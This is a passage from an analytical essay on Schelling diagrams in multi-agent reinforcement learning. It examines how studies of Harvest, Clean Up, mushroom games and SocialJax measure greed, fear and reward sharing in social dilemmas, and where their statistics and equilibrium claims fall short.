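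For larger groups, Schelling suggests ranking people by how many others must cooperate before they will. Suppose five players will cooperate once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others do, respectively. The first cooperates regardless, the second follows, and eventually all five cooperate. If the first player instead waits for one other, nobody starts, even though all five would continue if they were already cooperating. The average number they wait for rises only from 2 to 2.2, so a diagram for the average player could easily fail to show the difference.

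The diagram also assumes that only the number of cooperators matters, not who or where they are. Schelling gives an example in which position determines the outcome. Everyone needs 100 watts to read by and has a 60-watt bulb, and each neighbour's bulb adds half as much light as one's own. A person gets 120 watts if both neighbours' lights are on, but only 90 if one is. In a circle, everyone can read if all the lights are on. In a line, the people at the ends can't read, so they switch off their lights. Their neighbours then can't read either and do the same, and this continues until every light is off.

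Position can matter in a gridworld for similar reasons. Two agents that harvest sparingly may preserve a patch of apples if they share it, but in separate patches each may lose its apples to a neighbour that strips the patch. Both groups have two cooperators, so their returns are averaged together. Researchers can reduce the risk of a misleading average by varying which players cooperate and where they start. Five players can form ten different pairs of cooperators, so the three seeds that Guo and colleagues ran for each mixture could cover at most three of those pairs.

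R_c and R_d are averages over players who may earn very different amounts in the same episode. Suppose five cooperators earn an average of 30, while a lone defector among four cooperators earns an average of 25. The diagram shows no greed. But if one of the five does all the cleaning and earns 10 while the others earn 35, that player would gain 15 by defecting if it could earn the average defector's 25. Plotting each player's return as a dot behind the curves could make such cases visible.

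## What did Schelling diagrams show in shared-resource and public-goods gridworlds?

Researchers have mostly drawn Schelling diagrams for two kinds of gridworld. In a commons dilemma, players share a resource that any of them can deplete. In a public goods dilemma, players give up some reward to provide something that benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. Perolat and colleagues studied a commons, Hughes and colleagues studied one game of each kind, and an overlapping team later studied people playing a public goods game.

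### Twelve agents in an orchard

In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, twelve agents share an orchard for 1,000 steps and earn 1 for each apple. The chance that an apple grows back at each step depends on how many other apples lie within two squares of it. It is zero with none, 1 per cent with one or two, 5 per cent with three or four, and 10 per cent with more. Each agent can also tag others with a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. Tagging brings neither agent any direct reward or penalty.

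Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents learned to walk towards apples and largely stopped firing the beam, having found no use for it. Apples stayed plentiful. The agents then became so good at harvesting that they emptied the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned that tagging a rival left more of the scarce apples for the tagger. They went on to tag each other even when apples were more abundant, but the group's total return recovered and slightly exceeded its early level.

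Tagging helped sustain the apples because tagged agents were temporarily removed from play and could not eat. If each agent is tagged after every 50 steps in play and then misses 25, on average only eight of the twelve agents are harvesting, so the apples have more time to grow back. With the tagging beam disabled, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes sustainability in this kind of game to excluding competitors rather than to voluntary restraint.

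### Is tagging dominant?

Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for a choice between a policy that tags and one that doesn't. They report that after 3,000 episodes of training, tagging was dominant, meaning that it gave an agent a higher return whatever the others did. All twelve agents would therefore tag in equilibrium, but the average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers.

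To check the claim that tagging is dominant, let R_tag(k) and R_non(k) be the average returns of taggers and non-taggers in a group with k non-taggers in total. When a tagger stops tagging, the number of non-taggers rises by one, so the claim holds only if R_tag(k) > R_non(k + 1) for every k from 0 to 11.

It is unclear whether the diagram makes this comparison. The paper says it plots the non-taggers' curve against the number of other non-taggers, which would be correct. But it also says this curve meets the average for the whole group at twelve non-taggers, and an agent in a group of twelve has only eleven others. That description fits a diagram plotted against the total number of non-taggers, which would compare taggers with non-taggers in the same group.

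With six or more non-taggers, tagging earns a higher return than not tagging on either reading. The paper reports that each additional non-tagger in that range lowers the other non-taggers' returns. R_non(k + 1) is therefore below R_non(k), which is below R_tag(k).

The claim that universal tagging is an equilibrium is less well supported. An equilibrium requires R_tag(0) to be at least as high as R_non(1), so that no agent gains by being the only one to stop tagging. Comparing agents within a group cannot test this, because a group of twelve taggers has no non-taggers. One agent in twelve is a small difference, and the claim may well be right, but it doesn't follow from comparing the two groups' returns.

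### Would everyone be better off without the beam?

A mixture of seven non-taggers and five taggers earns more on average than twelve taggers. The average falls again with more than seven non-taggers, and Perolat and colleagues don't say whether twelve non-taggers earn more or less than twelve taggers.

Not tagging counts as cooperation in a sequential social dilemma only if everyone does better when nobody tags than when everyone does. This condition may fail here, because during training the agents emptied the orchard when they were skilled at harvesting but had not yet learned to tag. The paper uses Schelling's neutral labels, L for taggers and R for non-taggers, and doesn't call non-taggers cooperators.

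The higher average may also come mostly from gains to the five taggers. Once there are more than five non-taggers, each further player who stops tagging helps the remaining taggers and hurts the other non-taggers. One likely reason is that taggers face fewer rivals who can remove them, while non-taggers face more competition for apples. In Schelling's many-person Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, everyone benefits when another player cooperates.

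The diagram after 500 episodes shows another pattern, in which each agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the others. The taggers were therefore the cooperators, if cooperating means doing what benefits the other agents.

The label is also hard to interpret at that stage, because most agents had learned not to fire the beam. The appendix describes the two groups as agents with and without the ability to tag, so an early "tagger" may have been an agent that could fire but rarely did, except when it took a random action.

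The team drew similar diagrams for three other pairs of groups:

- fast and slow agents
- agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9
- agents with small networks (one hidden layer of 5 units) and larger ones (two layers of 32 units).

None of these is obviously a choice between cooperating and defecting. For example, a more patient agent has more reason to let apples grow back, but also more reason to remove a rival, as in Gathering. The appendix presents these diagrams without discussing them, but they show that the method can estimate the incentive to switch between any two kinds of policy, even when it is unclear which one is cooperative.

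*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) found a clearer contrast with a different label. In a two-agent version of the orchard, it defined cooperation as never removing the other agent and sometimes waiting for apples to regrow. Two cooperators earned about 0.3 each per step, while two defectors, who attacked each other and stripped the orchard, earned about 0.06. Unlike the label based on tagging, this one includes restraint in harvesting. But because it combines two behaviours, the fivefold difference can't be attributed to either one.

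### Greed and fear in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Harvest, a commons game, and Cleanup, a public goods game. In both games, the beam takes 50 points from its target and 1 from the agent that fires it, but it doesn't remove anyone from the game, so agents can't use it to protect the apples by reducing the number of harvesters, which is what agents did in the twelve-agent orchard.

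In Harvest, cooperators could not pick apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, defectors could not clean, and cooperators received a small group reward.

The Cleanup diagram shows greed but no fear. An agent earns more by staying in the orchard when the other four reliably clean, but it doesn't lose by cleaning alone when none of them do.

The absence of fear follows almost entirely from the rules. The river starts with so much waste that no apples can grow, so five agents that cannot clean earn zero, and a lone cleaner cannot earn less than that, leaving fines aside. The first condition is also easy to meet, because five cooperators earn more than five defectors if they eat any apples. The team mainly needed the simulation to find out whether there was greed and whether cooperators earned more together than alone.

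Even without fear, agents may not start cleaning. *SocialJax* also found greed in its version of the game, where apples grow only if at least three agents clean. With fewer than three cleaners, cleaners and defectors would both earn nothing from new apples. No agent would gain by being the first to clean, so a group with no cleaners could stay that way.

The motives for defecting in Harvest are harder to establish. Hughes and colleagues say the game meets their definition of a social dilemma, which requires greed or fear, but they don't say which it has. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents diagrams for both games and concludes that a single agent has a reason to defect, although even exploited cooperators earn more than they would if everyone defected.

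If that also holds for a lone cooperator, the dilemma in Harvest involves greed but not fear. This would be surprising, because four defectors can eat whatever the restrained agent leaves. Restraint would have to preserve some patches that the others don't reach in time.

Later diagrams of Harvest games differ. The Harvest games in *SocialJax* have fear but no greed, meaning that an agent does better by cooperating if all the others cooperate, but not if some of them defect. In the most open map, a single defector severely reduces everyone else's return. Willis and colleagues found that an agent in their version always did better by defecting. These results don't contradict one another, because the games have different maps and rules and the teams used different policies, but they do mean that games called "Harvest" can have different incentives.

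### Is "prove" the right word?

Hughes and colleagues write that their diagrams "prove" that the two environments are social dilemmas. This claim has some justification, because their definition applies to a game together with two sets of policies, so they only had to find one pair of sets that met the conditions.

The Schelling diagrams provide evidence that the learned policies face a social dilemma, but they don't prove it. The returns are estimates, and the paper doesn't say how many episodes or training runs they come from. The evidence is also limited to Cleanup and Harvest as played by these agents, and two of the four groups of agents played under restrictions that the ordinary game doesn't impose.

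The diagrams also don't test Hughes and colleagues' claim that both games are intertemporal, meaning that a defecting policy earns the most over a sufficiently short period, even though defection harms the group later. Both curves show returns over an entire episode, and testing this claim would require comparing returns over the first few steps from a given state. The rules make the claim plausible, because an agent can eat an apple immediately while the benefit of cleaning or restraint comes later.

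### People cleaning a river

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 120 people played Clean Up in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which players could identify one another and see how much each had cleaned, and seven in which they could not. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the same experiment with a revised interpretation and almost the same supplement.

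People could act as they liked, so the team classified them by how many cleaning steps they took in an episode. To set the boundary, the team used Jenks natural breaks, a method that divides values into groups that are as uniform as possible. Players with at least 76 cleaning steps counted as cooperators, and the rest as defectors.

An episode lasted 2,000 steps, so a cooperator might have spent less than 4 per cent of it cleaning. The boundary was also close to the average player's behaviour. Groups cleaned for a total of 396 steps on average when players were identifiable and 337 when they were anonymous, or about 79 steps per player (above the boundary) and 67 (below it).

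The team measured payoffs in apples, leaving out fines. The four averages at the ends of the diagram were:

| Group | Player | Average apples |
|---|---|---|
| Five cooperators | Each cooperator | 372.2 |
| Four cooperators, one defector | The defector | 465.5 |
| One cooperator, four defectors | The cooperator | 150.0 |
| Five defectors | Each defector | 109.6 |

Greed was therefore about 93 apples and fear about −40, as in Chicken. The absence of fear is more informative here than in the 2018 study because fear was possible under the rules. Each episode started with a clean river and a full orchard, so defectors could eat even if nobody cleaned.

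McKee and colleagues tested each condition with a t-test that treats observations as independent. The result for greed was highly significant, while the result for fear was strongly in the opposite direction. But each person played fourteen episodes, and players in an episode shared an orchard, so the observations were not independent and the p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

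The averages also don't reliably show how switching between defection and cooperation would change a player's earnings. Lone cooperators and groups of five defectors were not necessarily the same people, or equally skilled, so a lone cooperator may have earned more partly because their group was better at the game. The team could have reduced this problem by comparing episodes played by the same group, though a player's decision to clean might still have depended on how the episode was going.

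The agents in the study had a separate reward for keeping up with the group's cleaning, as a model of people's concern for their reputation. The team did not draw a new diagram for these agents. It reproduced the one for Cleanup from 2018 and reported that it met the conditions for greed but not fear. (The notation there consistently counts cooperating co-players, which avoids the mismatch in the original formulas.)

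That diagram is weaker evidence about the agents in the new study. They trained with a dirty river and an empty orchard but were evaluated with a clean river and a full orchard. The argument that five defectors must earn nothing therefore doesn't apply to the evaluation, so the earlier diagram cannot rule out fear there.

### A second test: the sign reversal

McKee and colleagues also used a test that compares players' contributions with their earnings, without dividing players into cooperators and defectors. In a social dilemma, players who contribute more should earn less than others in their group, but groups that contribute more should earn more on average.

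The team fitted one regression for each relationship:

- Each extra cleaning step relative to the group's average went with 0.97 fewer apples relative to the group's average (95 per cent interval: 0.88 to 1.06).
- Each extra step in a group's average amount of cleaning went with 3.69 more apples per player (interval: 3.42 to 3.97).

Both signs were as expected, and the researchers took them as evidence for a social dilemma. The test has the advantage of using the full range of contributions, so it treats someone who cleaned for 75 steps almost the same as someone who cleaned for 76, and very differently from someone who never cleaned.

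However, the reversal can also occur in a game where cooperating always pays. The standard public goods game that the team used to explain the test shows why. Each of n players starts with e tokens and contributes c_k of them. The experimenter multiplies the total contribution by M and divides the result equally, so player k earns

u_k = e − c_k + (M/n) × Σc_j.

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back M/n. Contributing leaves the player worse off if M < n and the group better off if M > 1, so the game is a dilemma when 1 < M < n.

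But everyone in a group receives the same share of the pot. When we subtract the group's average payoff from a player's payoff, that share cancels out:

u_k − ū = −(c_k − c̄).

The slope within a group is therefore −1 whatever M is. The slope across groups is M − 1, which is positive whenever M is greater than 1. With four players, the test gives these results:

| M | Slope within groups | Slope across groups | Gain from contributing one more token | Dilemma? |
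|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | No |
| 1.6 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | Yes |
| 6 | −1 | 5 | 0.5 | No |

With M at 6, a player gains half a token for each one it contributes, even if nobody else contributes. It has no temptation to defect, but the signs still reverse. For the same reason, the earlier five-player game, in which a cooperator gave up 10 and everyone received 12, would also pass.

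Like the printed conditions for fear and greed, the test compares a player's payoff with the payoffs of the rest of its group, not with what the player would earn by changing only its own contribution. McKee and colleagues correctly say that in the standard game, contributing lowers a player's payoff when all else is equal, but their first regression doesn't measure that effect.

### What the two slopes imply together

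We can combine the slopes to estimate the missing quantity. If one player in a group of n contributes one more unit, its contribution relative to the average rises by (n − 1)/n and the average itself rises by 1/n. In a linear game, the effect on its own payoff is

within-group slope × (n − 1)/n + across-group slope × 1/n.

For the people in Clean Up, this is −0.97 × 0.8 + 3.69 × 0.2, or about −0.04 apples per cleaning step. If the errors in the two slopes are independent, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from −0.13 to 0.05. The regressions therefore don't establish that an extra step of cleaning left a player with fewer apples overall.

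This is only a rough calculation. Groups that cleaned more may also have been better at picking apples, in which case the slope across groups is too steep and the true loss from cleaning is larger than estimated. The relationship may not be linear either.

The Schelling diagram suggests that the incentive to clean depends on how many others clean. A player who cleaned alone got about 40 more apples than a player in a group of five defectors, but a player who cleaned alongside four others got about 93 fewer than if they had defected. A single average slope combines these cases, so it can be close to zero even when the incentives are strong at both ends. For Clean Up, the greed in the Schelling diagram is therefore better evidence of a dilemma than the sign reversal, despite the problems with classifying players by their records.

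### What each labelling rule could reveal

The labels also determine which question each diagram answers:

| Diagram | Who counts as a defector | What the diagram can estimate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues, orchard | An agent that tags, or can tag | What an agent gains by having a tagging policy | Whether an agent gains by harvesting sparingly |
| Hughes and colleagues, Cleanup | An agent that cannot clean | What an agent earns if it leaves all cleaning to others | How much the cooperators clean |
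| Hughes and colleagues, Harvest | An agent that can pick anywhere | What an agent gives up by sparing sparse patches | How greedily the unrestricted agents harvest |
| McKee and colleagues, people | A player who cleaned for fewer than 76 steps | What players with each kind of record earned | What the same player would have earned with the other record |

The two diagrams from 2018 have opposite weaknesses. In Cleanup, the researchers know that defectors don't clean, but a cooperator may do little cleaning. In another experiment in the same paper, groups of five agents that disliked earning more than others reached a high total return even though only two of them cleaned consistently. A group of five "cooperators" may likewise contain several agents that mostly eat, in which case R_c(5) is not the return from five agents cleaning.

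In Harvest, the researchers know that cooperators leave sparse patches alone, but a defector is just an agent without that restriction. If a defector learns some restraint from its own reward, the cooperator and defector curves will be closer together than if it stripped every patch.

Human players were labelled cooperators or defectors only by how many steps they spent cleaning. A player who cleaned for 75 steps counted as a defector, so some defectors helped to grow the apples they ate. The diagram therefore compares people who cleaned more with people who cleaned less, although in the 2025 version Hughes and colleagues describe the analysis as comparing policies that clean and eat with policies that only eat.

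## Can a game look like a dilemma because of the policies chosen to test it?

A payoff matrix or Schelling diagram compares only the policies researchers put into it. Wellman and colleagues call the game among those policies a restricted game. In the full game a player can use any policy, so an equilibrium of the restricted game may not be an equilibrium of the full one.

In the orchard example, mutual stripping is an equilibrium if the only alternative is to pick sparingly. Suppose a third policy strips the patches nearest its rival, spares the others, and collects 26 apples against a stripping agent. Two stripping agents collect 20 each, so either would gain 6 by switching to the third policy. Mutual stripping is therefore not an equilibrium of the full game.

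To confirm an equilibrium, researchers need to know what a player would earn from every policy it could switch to. With five interchangeable players and only two policies, each player has just one alternative to test, but researchers could never test every possible policy in a gridworld. The same limit applies when Guo and colleagues make cooperators and defectors by prompting a language model, since a player given a third prompt might earn more than either.

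Greed is the finding most likely to hold in the full game. If a defector earns more among four cooperators than a fifth cooperator would, it can still do so when more policies are available, so the five cooperators are not in equilibrium, sampling error aside. Fear is less likely to hold, because it shows only that one kind of defector does better than one kind of cooperator when everyone else defects. Some other policy might do better than both and also help the group. A diagram without greed shows only that the tested defectors couldn't exploit the tested cooperators.

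*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) defines a social dilemma through the equilibria of the full game, so the definition doesn't depend on which policies someone labels as cooperators and defectors. It uses the price of anarchy, usually the highest total return the players could reach divided by their total return in the worst equilibrium. A Markov game has a social dilemma if this ratio is above 1. However, researchers can't list every equilibrium of a typical gridworld, so they would still have to estimate the ratio from policies they can find.

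### Training a new agent against fixed players

Researchers can look for a better policy by fixing the other players' policies and training a new agent against them. The fixed players are then part of the environment, so this is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. If the new agent earns more reward than the policy it replaced, the original policies were not in equilibrium.

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wright, 2016) applied this test to a simulated stock market with 25 traders and a market maker, a dealer that constantly offers to buy and sell. An earlier study had found equilibria among a small set of trading strategies. Wright trained new traders with several learning algorithms, and their earnings levelled off at or near what the equilibrium strategies earned.

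If a learner searches poorly, its failure to find a better policy means little. Wright therefore first checked that the same algorithms could improve on strategies that were not in equilibrium, and they consistently did. No learner could try every policy, so Wright presents the failed search only as evidence that little improvement was possible.

L. Julian Schvartzman and Michael Wellman had already turned this kind of search into a loop in 2009. They added each better strategy to the restricted game, found the new equilibrium, and trained again until the learner found nothing better. DeepMind researchers later built a similar loop, called policy space response oracles, around deep reinforcement learning. According to *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of these methods, an imperfect learner gives only a lower bound on regret, the most a player could gain by switching strategies.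 If a new agent collects 26 apples where a stripping agent collected 20, regret is at least 6. If it collects 18, regret could be zero or 10, because the learner may have missed a better strategy.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, compared learned opponents with the best possible response in small games where they could calculate it, and found that their method converged to the right answer. In larger games, their method also learned to exploit an agent based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. The best possible response is unknown in those games, so nobody can say how much more a perfect opponent would have gained.

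The same difficulty arises in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) with Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. A trained opponent earned about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly but only about 0.25 against later ones. Solly may have become harder to exploit, or its remaining weaknesses may have become harder for that opponent to find.

### How much reward must agents share?

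Willis and colleagues use a stricter definition of a dilemma than Hughes and colleagues do. It has three conditions:

1. Whatever the others do, the group's total is higher if a player cooperates than if it defects.
2. For each player, there is at least one combination of co-players' policies against which it earns more by defecting.
3. Every player earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.

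They also measure how strong a dilemma is, by letting agents share their rewards. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Its return after the exchange is

R_i′ = s × R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ R_j,

where the sum covers all the other players. With s at 1, each agent keeps everything. With s at 1/n, every agent receives the group's average. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share that agents can keep while each still prefers to cooperate whatever the others do:

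s* = max { s : R_i′ if i cooperates > R_i′ if i defects, for every player i and all choices by the others }.

In the earlier five-player example, cooperating costs a player 10 and gives everyone 3. A player that switches to cooperating loses 7 itself, while the other four gain 12 between them. After the exchange, the change in its return is

−7s + 12 × (1 − s)/4 = 3 − 10s.

This is positive when s is below 0.3, so the self-interest level is 0.3. At exactly 0.3, a player is indifferent. If a cooperator gave up 12 instead of 10, the level would fall to 0.25, because players would have to share more for cooperating to benefit them.

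Willis and colleagues estimated the level in a gridworld by training agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. Agents first learned the game alone, then with gradually more players, always on their own reward. The researchers then lowered s in stages and continued training. They reasoned that if agents abandoned selfish habits at a given s, cooperation was probably the only stable outcome there.

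They repeated the process with five random seeds. For each s, they used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group, to check whether the total return was worse than at the best s. They took s* to be the largest s whose total was not significantly worse, with a threshold of p = 0.1. These are the results near the estimates for two seven-player games, Commons Harvest (an orchard) and Clean Up (the river game):

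| Share kept, s | Commons Harvest: mean total | p-value | Clean Up: mean total | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 0.01 | 3,646 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 540 | Best | 4,173 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 0.17 | 4,613 | Best |
| 0.22 | 524 | 0.27 | 4,289 | 0.20 |

Willis and colleagues therefore put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest, and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. At 0.29, an apple that an agent picks is worth two and a half times as much to it as an apple that another agent picks.

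The difference between the games is less certain than these ranges suggest. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, the result for Clean Up at 0.29 would no longer count as worse, and both games would have the range 0.29 to 0.33. The method also treats a failure to detect a difference as a sign of full cooperation, so an experiment with few seeds will tend to overestimate the level.

"Full cooperation" here also means the best that training achieved. In Commons Harvest, even the best groups of seven collected fewer apples in total than one trained agent did alone. Willis and colleagues note that agents sharing their rewards equally would all have been better off if one had harvested alone while the other six stood in an empty corner. The agents never learned that arrangement, or a better one in which all seven harvest with restraint.

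### Defectors that clean the river

Willis and colleagues then drew Schelling diagrams to check their definition. For each of these two games, they took defectors from a training run in which agents kept all their reward and cooperators from a run in which agents kept the share s*.

Commons Harvest met all three conditions for a social dilemma. The defectors typically took the last apple in a patch, while the cooperators showed more restraint. Total reward rose with every additional cooperator, but an agent always earned more by defecting.

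In Clean Up, cooperators and defectors both cleaned, but the defectors usually waited until the river was dirtier. In a recording from before the agents began to share rewards, for example, three of the seven agents cleaned at the start, left to eat when apples appeared, and returned only when pollution had stopped the apples growing. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples, but received part of the reward for every apple the others ate.

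Willis and colleagues conclude that Clean Up is a dilemma too. Their diagram measures what an agent gains by leaving the cleaning until later, whereas the defectors that Hughes and colleagues used could not clean at all. The total payoff jumps between one and two cooperators, because at least two agents have to clean at once to reduce the pollution.

### Externality Mushrooms

The third game that Willis and colleagues tested, Externality Mushrooms, looks like a dilemma from its rewards. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes the suite of games it comes from, calls it a sequential social dilemma in the sense of the 2017 definition. Five agents walk around eating mushrooms, and each colour pays differently:

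| Mushroom | Reward to the eater | Reward to each of the other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |

Agents can also eat orange mushrooms, which give the eater a reward of −0.1 and may destroy red ones. An agent that eats a red mushroom instead of a green one immediately gets 0.6 more reward, but the group's total reward is half as large.

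Willis and colleagues trained five agents directly in this game, each on its own reward. The agents ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, and all earned little. As one would expect in a social dilemma, each agent seems to have taken the larger private reward, and the group ended up worse off.

But the agents were also failing to maximise their own rewards. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and each green mushroom eaten gives every agent a reward of 0.4, no matter which agent eats it. Over a whole episode, an agent therefore got more reward for itself by eating green mushrooms.

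A rough calculation shows how the delayed rewards can overtake the immediate one. According to *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), which used the same game, eating a green mushroom releases three green spores, each with a 0.4 chance of becoming a mushroom. That makes 1.2 new green mushrooms on average. If somebody eats those, and then eats the ones that grow from them, the first green mushroom has brought its eater

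0.4 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2²) ≈ 1.46.

A red mushroom brings 1. Both also release the same number of red spores, so those cancel out. The calculation ignores the time an agent can't move while digesting, the mushrooms that spoil before anyone reaches them, and the limited space on the map. It also assumes somebody keeps eating the green mushrooms.

PPO had trouble discovering this because much of the reward arrives long after the agent has eaten, and often when a different agent eats. Agents that started alone and had other players added one at a time did discover it. A green mushroom gives each of n players a reward of 2/n, which is 2 for an agent alone, 1 with two players and 0.4 with five, so an agent playing alone has an immediate reason to prefer green. By the time there were enough players for red to give the larger immediate reward, the agents had already learned to eat green mushrooms and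 could experience the later benefits.

For the Schelling diagram, Willis and colleagues used agents from this gradual training as cooperators and agents trained directly with five players as defectors. Every agent in both groups had learned only from its own reward. An agent generally earned more by choosing the cooperative policy. The group's total reward was highest with four cooperators and one defector, so the game failed the first condition, which requires every switch to cooperation to raise the total.

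Sharing rewards gave a similar result. It raised the group's total reward in the other two games, but here the total fell slightly as agents shared more. Willis and colleagues suggest that sharing made it harder for each agent to learn the best selfish strategy, which already served the group well.

### How firm is the negative result?

The total payoff is highest with one defector, but this is weaker evidence against a dilemma than the individual gain from cooperating. Schelling's example with the average of 3.06 would fail the first condition in the same way, although everyone in it has a reason to defect. An agent that earns more by cooperating, however, has no temptation to defect under this definition or the looser one from Hughes and colleagues.

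The negative result also comes from a restricted game. The defectors had learned in groups where almost everyone ate red mushrooms, so they had never practised exploiting agents that eat green. A new agent trained against four fixed green-eaters might learn to eat red while collecting 0.4 from every green mushroom the others eat. If it earned more than a fifth green-eater would in its place, the game would have greed. Willis and colleagues did not run this test. But all five green-eaters trained together, each on its own reward, and kept eating green, so a profitable way to exploit the others was at least not easy to find.

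Another possible conflict is between green and blue mushrooms. A blue mushroom gives the eater no reward but gives the group 3. A group that ate green mushrooms for selfish reasons might do still better by eating more blue ones, but no agent would have an immediate reason to eat them. Willis and colleagues raise this possibility. Sharing rewards did not lead their agents to a higher total reward. This could mean either that blue mushrooms weren't worth the longer digestion time or that the agents again failed to learn the mushrooms' value.

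The experiment does show that selfish learners can do badly as a group even when there is no conflict of interest between the behaviour they learned and a better alternative. Training can also make a real dilemma look worse. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents, all using one neural network, to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a square lattice. With the payoffs held constant, cooperation collapsed when the agents made more random choices during training. Dividing the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, consistently made the collapse less severe. The collapse was worst when the payoffs strongly favoured defection, so incentives mattered, but they could not alone explain the amount of defection.

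### Nine games in SocialJax

*SocialJax* contains its own version of the mushroom game and reaches a different conclusion. The suite has nine games, each with a Schelling diagram. The diagrams use agents trained on common reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual reward as defectors, with returns averaged over 30 episodes.

The diagrams come from learned policies, but an appendix also matches each game to a classic type of dilemma:

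| Game | Cooperative choice | Main incentive in the diagram | Type in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Take only coins of one's own colour | Fear | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Harvest: Open, Closed and Partnership | Leave apples to regrow | Fear | Tragedy of the commons |
| Gift Refinement | Give away tokens, which triples them | Fear | Stag Hunt |
| Mushrooms | Eat mushrooms that reward others | Fear | Chicken |
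| Clean Up | Clean the river | Greed | Tragedy of the commons |
| Coop Mining | Mine gold together | Greed | Stag Hunt |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collect "cooperate" tokens | Greed | Prisoner's Dilemma |

The six games with fear show no greed. In Harvest: Closed, the orchard is split between two rooms, and a lone defector does less damage than on the open map because it has to find its way from one room to the other. In Coop Mining, cooperators tend to ignore the iron that an agent can mine alone, so a defector can collect more of it.

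Several of these readings don't fit the classic types. Chicken has greed without fear, but the Mushrooms diagram shows fear. The Stag Hunt has fear without greed, but the Coop Mining diagram mainly shows greed. Rewards in the Arena game follow a matrix with R = 3, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 1, in which greed and fear are both 2, but the paper describes the diagram as showing primarily greed.

The diagram for Coins shows no greed, but the game's rules suggest that it should. Taking a coin of the other colour penalises only the partner. Against a partner that takes only its own colour, an agent could earn more than a cooperator by behaving exactly like one but also picking up any coin of the other colour in its path. The full game must therefore have greed, unless the partner responds in some way. The diagram probably lacks it because the trained defectors collected coins less efficiently than the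 trained cooperators.

### Two versions of the mushroom game

The Mushrooms result in *SocialJax* differs from that of Willis and colleagues partly because the games differ. Red, green and blue mushrooms give the same rewards in both and regrow with the same probabilities. But in *SocialJax*, eating an orange mushroom reduces every agent's reward by 0.2, and digestion takes 10, 15 and 20 steps for red, green and blue. Digestion takes 0, 5 and 10 steps in *Melting Pot 2.0*, while the 2023 paper with the spore rules gives 0, 10 and 15 for what it calls the unmodified game. These differences could matter because an agent that digests instantly can go straight to its next mushroom.

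The digestion times alone are unlikely to explain the new result, because they make red mushrooms less attractive in *SocialJax*. Digesting a red mushroom takes 10 steps there and none in the original.

The cooperators also differ. In *SocialJax* they learned from common reward, under which blue mushrooms are the most valuable. Groups trained this way ate about 20 blue mushrooms, while groups trained on individual reward ate about 4. An agent that eats blue mushrooms among defectors gives its co-players rewards and gets little back, which would produce fear. Willis and colleagues' cooperators had learned from their own rewards that green mushrooms were worthwhile, so they had less to lose when their co-players defected. In both diagrams, an agent is better off cooperating when all the others do.

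*SocialJax* also tested reward exchange, with very different results. Returns in Mushrooms rose from 232 with individual reward to 415 when agents weighted a co-player's reward half as much as their own. The paper concludes that all nine games need some exchange to produce good outcomes, and says that exchange resolves a conflict between individual and collective incentives.

Sharing rewards can raise returns for another reason, however. It changes which mushroom pays most at once, so agents no longer need to discover the delayed benefit of eating green. The reward formula gives these immediate values to an eater in a group of five:

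| Weight on a co-player's reward, relative to one's own | Share kept, s | Red | Green | Blue | Mean return in *SocialJax* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 232 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 342 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 415 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 410 |
| 1 (common reward) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 398 |

At weights of 0.5 and above, both green and blue give a higher immediate reward than red, and returns are close to their highest. Returns would increase under these rewards whether the agent had failed to look ahead or had understood the game and chosen to free-ride, so the increase can't be used to tell which was the case.

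Willis and colleagues could distinguish them better because their agents had learned the game gradually before sharing any reward. *SocialJax* doesn't describe any such preparation. Training its agents with one player, then two, and so on would show how much of the gap between 232 and 415 they could close with individual reward alone.

### From a matrix to a Nash equilibrium

In their stag hunt study, Yasir and colleagues make a stronger claim about the full game. They acknowledge that researchers often can't formally verify an equilibrium in games of this kind, but they take their three payoff matrices as empirical evidence that the foragers had reached a Nash equilibrium.

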